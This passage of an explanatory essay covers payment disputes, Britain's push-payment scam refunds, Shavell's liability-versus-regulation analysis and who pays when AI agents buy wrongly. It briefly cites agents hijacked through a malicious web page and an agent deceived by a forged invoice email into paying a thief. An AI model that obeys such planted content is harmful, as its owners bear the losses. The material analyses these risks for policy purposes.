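Companies that sell help with disputes publish the highest figures. *The Chargeback Gap*, a page by the payment software company Spark, repeats the claim that false disputes make up as much as 80% of fraud-related chargebacks for many merchants. Part of the difference arises because this figure covers only fraud-related chargebacks. Mastercard puts all kinds of fraud at around 45% of merchants' chargebacks, so 80% of those would be 36% of the total. That is still well above 21%, and it describes badly affected merchants rather than the average one. Visa and Mastercard also sell dispute tools, so they have a commercial interest in their figures too, but between one in seven and one in five seems a reasonable working estimate.

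A false dispute can cost the merchant more than the sale. Mastercard puts the average US chargeback at $110 and the merchant's average handling cost at $128, so losing an average dispute costs the merchant about $238. The cardholder's bank spends only $9 to $10 on each dispute. Since merchants pay most of the cost of weak screening, banks have little reason to question a customer they want to keep.

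Newer network rules shift some of this cost. If a merchant sends enough evidence that the cardholder made the purchase, the loss moves to the cardholder's bank. The banks that Mattei and van Wezel asked then charge the cardholder in 64% of cases and absorb the loss in the other 36%, though only 11 banks answered this question. Cardholders sometimes bear losses from real fraud too. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2026) found that cardholders' losses on in-person debit card payments over one type of US network rose by 8 cents per $1,000 spent (0.8 basis points) between 2021 and 2023, while merchants' and banks' losses fell.

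### Britain's refunds for people tricked into paying

Britain has, in effect, run a large test of Chan and colleagues' worry. Since 7 October 2024 its banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities that pay from one UK account to another.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, describes the refund terms. A bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim and may keep back an *excess*, or deductible, of up to £100. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. The rules don't cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or ordinary disputes over goods. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring its warnings. The consumer group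 Which? explains in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* that vulnerable customers don't pay the excess, and that the regulator first planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after some banks objected. More than 99% of refundable claims fall within the lower cap.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that people had made about 438,300 claims by the end of March 2026, of which 301,500 qualified. Banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying cases. To compare the periods before and after the rule, Frontier used a broader measure that includes many losses outside it. On that measure, refunds rose from 54% of losses to 65%.

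Fraud also seems to have fallen at first. Frontier estimates that monthly losses in the rule's first year were 21% below their 2023 average, a reduction of £73 million a year. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Total refunds did not change, because banks refunded a larger share of smaller losses.

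UK Finance (2026), which represents the banks, points out that losses rose by 19% in 2025 in its own figures. It counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the victim sends the money. A woman who paid into a fake investment in June 2024 and found out a year later would appear in UK Finance's 2025 total but in Frontier's figures for the period before the rule. Frontier's method, though, leaves out recent scams that victims haven't yet discovered. UK Finance also includes international payments and larger companies.

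The difference in dates explains less as time passes. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), using UK Finance's data, reports that losses in the first half of 2026 rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million (coincidentally the same figure as the refunds), and cases rose 25%. Many of those scams must have taken place under the new rule. Some fraud has probably also moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Frontier found that losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period, though they were already growing before the rule began.

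The strongest evidence that the rule worked comes from comparing banks. Before the rule, a bank whose customers received stolen money usually paid nothing. Once such banks became liable for half, the five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by 23% at most. Banks with unusually bad figures one year tend to improve the next anyway, so the rule may not account for all of the improvement. But the banks told Frontier that the rule had prompted or sped up many of their new controls.

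### Did customers become careless?

The Payment Systems Regulator said in July 2026 that there was no evidence of the reckless behaviour that some people had predicted. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care, and that share has recently fallen. They rejected 0.2% of claims, worth 0.5% of the money, because the customer had invented the scam.

A moderate change in behaviour would not show up in these rejection rates. A customer who reads warnings a little less closely is not grossly negligent, and banks told Frontier that the gross negligence exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. In an early review, the Payment Systems Regulator found that only 23% of the firms that received claims had used it. A few banks also suspect that false claims have increased but can't prove it.

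Customers may have behaved as before for the simpler reason that most didn't know about the guarantee, so it couldn't make them careless. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed. Most people also find being cheated upsetting, even when someone else bears the loss. Neither point applies well to a company that runs agents. Its managers would read the refund terms before deciding how many payments a clerk should check, and they would treat a refunded mistake as a routine accounting entry. The British result is therefore only weak evidence that agents' owners would stay careful.

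This evidence better supports putting part of the loss on whoever can prevent it. Customers risk at most £100 on most claims, so they have little financial reason to be careful. The receiving banks have much more money at risk, and they can close the accounts that thieves use. For agents, the nearest equivalent is a developer who has to pay part of each refund, since the developer can fix a fault for all users at once.

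### Liability after harm, or rules before it

In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when it is better to make people pay for the harm they cause and when to require precautions in advance. People who expect to pay for all the harm they cause have a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without an inspector telling them which ones. Shavell identified four conditions that determine whether this works.

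The first is who knows more about the risks. Liability has an advantage if the people running an activity understand its risks better than a regulator does. The wholesaler knows which suppliers it pays, how often they change banks and what a clerk's time costs, so it can set better limits for itself than a general rule would. It knows much less about how the model responds to a forged email. The developer knows more, and a regulator that collects reports from many companies might learn of a new kind of attack before either of them.

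The second is ability to pay. A company with $50,000 can't lose more than that, so it has no financial reason to guard against a $5 million loss more carefully than a $50,000 one. The wholesaler can absorb $18,400. A two-person firm whose agent can delete the records of a thousand customers probably can't pay for the damage, so the case for required precautions or compulsory insurance is much stronger for such a firm.

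People also take less care if they expect to avoid paying for the harm they cause. Suppose an agent's mistake causes $1,000 of harm but victims trace it only half the time. The owner then expects to pay $500 on average, and won't spend $600 to prevent the mistake. Payments usually leave a clear record, but if a list of invoices leaks, the suppliers who later receive convincing forged emails may never learn where the thief got their names.

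The last condition is administrative cost. A liability system costs money only when harm occurs, while an approval rule costs money on every action. If a check costs 8 cents and one action in 1,000 goes wrong, checking costs $80 per mistake. By Mastercard's figures, handling a card dispute costs the merchant and the cardholder's bank about $138 combined. So the cost advantage that Shavell describes for liability can disappear when mistakes are common and disputes are expensive. If only one action in 10,000 goes wrong, the same check costs $800 per mistake, and liability is cheaper again.

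Shavell concluded that neither approach is generally enough on its own. In a companion paper, he showed that the best required standard is often lower when people also face liability, because liability gives those who pose unusual risks a reason to do more than the minimum. For agents, that might mean a few fixed requirements, such as a spending cap and a log that the agent can't edit, with the owner liable for the rest.

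An owner who has to pay for mistakes can choose an approval gate, an outbox or a backup, whichever prevents the most harm for the money. Liability therefore doesn't favour undo over gates, and it isn't itself a form of undo.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

Suppose a student in the United States gives an agent her debit card details and asks for one $60 textbook. The agent orders ten, and the shop ships all ten.

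A consumer's bank has to refund an *unauthorised* transfer, but the federal Regulation E defines the term narrowly. Someone other than the consumer must have started the transfer without actual authority, and the consumer must have received no benefit from it. If she gave someone her card or login, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. According to the official commentary, this applies even if the person goes beyond her instructions. If she lent her card to a friend who bought ten books, more than she had asked for, she would have to pay.

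The rule refers to a "person", which it defines as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, but that probably doesn't help her. If the agent counts as the friend, the exclusion applies, and if it counts as a tool, she made the purchase herself. She would have a better case if a criminal had hijacked the agent through a malicious web page, because the criminal never had her permission. The commentary treats transfers as unauthorised when a thief obtains the card or login by fraud or robbery. But a hijacker may only cause the agent to use her card details, without ever obtaining them, and the rule was not written for that case.

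With a credit card, federal law limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50. The test for unauthorised use is different but no easier for her to meet, because a purchase also counts as authorised if the agent had *apparent* authority. A shop that receives correct card details from an agent she chose can reasonably believe that she allowed the purchase. Visa and Mastercard promise cardholders zero liability, not even the $50, but only for unauthorised use. Mastercard also requires the cardholder to have taken reasonable care of the card, and a bank might question whether giving it to an experimental agent counts as reasonable care.

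The networks' other grounds for a dispute apply no matter who placed the order. If the books never arrive or are the wrong edition, she can dispute the charge as usual. If the shop delivered exactly what her agent ordered, none of these grounds applies, and she depends on the shop's returns policy.

| What went wrong | Who probably pays |
|---|---|
| The agent bought the wrong item or quantity, and the shop delivered it | The student, unless the shop accepts a return |
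| The shop didn't deliver | The shop, or its acquirer |
| A thief used stolen card details without her agent | The shop for most online purchases, or her bank if the shop verified the buyer |
| A thief hijacked her agent | Unclear, though she has a reasonable claim |

A customer whose agent buys ten books when she wanted one may be tempted to tell her bank that she never bought them. In a sense that is true, because the agent placed the order. Agents could therefore further blur the line between honest and false disputes. Many people already dispute purchases they made and forgot, and they are even less likely to recognise one that an agent made overnight. A signed payment mandate would help by showing whether she had allowed ten books or one.

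Companies have less protection than consumers because Regulation E covers only consumers. For wires, Article 4A generally treats an order as the company's own if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure it had agreed on with the company, and an agent using the company's login would normally pass that procedure. In the invoice fraud, the wholesaler therefore bears the $18,400 loss.

The British refund rule might not help either, even if the wholesaler were small enough to qualify. Frontier defines the fraud as one in which a consumer "is manipulated, deceived or persuaded" into authorising a payment. In the invoice fraud, the forged email deceived only the agent, so a bank could argue that no customer had been tricked. In July 2026 the regulator promised to consult on applying the rule more consistently, but its statement doesn't mention agents. The regulator also called for technology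 and telecoms companies to do more, and UK Finance wants them to help pay for fraud prevention because 58% of cases begin online and only banks refund victims. If UK Finance gets its way, it would be hard to exempt the companies that supply agents.

### Agents that pay in stablecoins

An agent can also pay in stablecoins. With x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, a website replies to an agent's request with a price, and the agent sends the request again with a payment attached. If the website takes the money and returns useless data, the agent's owner has no bank with which to dispute the charge. The seller can send a refund as a new payment, but doesn't have to. This is sensible for a one-cent purchase, because a dispute would cost far more than the loss. But someone buying a $900 espresso machine this way would have little recourse except a lawsuit.

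US law has not filled the gap. Spark recounts that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in January 2025 to extend Regulation E to stablecoins, then withdrew the proposal in May. The GENIUS Act, which became law that July, requires issuers to hold full reserves, but consumer groups complain that it doesn't make issuers correct errors or limit a customer's losses from fraud.

Buyers and sellers can add a dispute process themselves. Spark, which sells software for this purpose, favours a programmed escrow that pays the seller after a set period unless the buyer objects, for example 24 hours for digital goods or 14 days for physical ones. Purchases under $25 would be final at once. Kleros, an existing service, sends disputes to jurors drawn at random from holders of its tokens. Jurors earn a fee if they vote with the majority and lose tokens if they vote against it. This rewards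 them for predicting how the others will vote, which may not lead them to the truth.

An escrow with a dispute window allows the false disputes that final payments prevent. A buyer who has received the espresso machine can still object on day 13, and the jurors must decide whom to believe from the same photographs and delivery records a card network would use. Escrow also has no acquirer to cover refunds the seller doesn't pay, so a buyer who discovers a fault on day 15, after the program has released the money, has nobody to refund her.

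Visa lets banks settle what they owe one another in stablecoins, at a rate of about $7 billion a year by April 2026, according to Spark. This changes only the settlement behind the card, so the cardholder can still request a chargeback, and the merchant still pays for that right through card fees and disputes.
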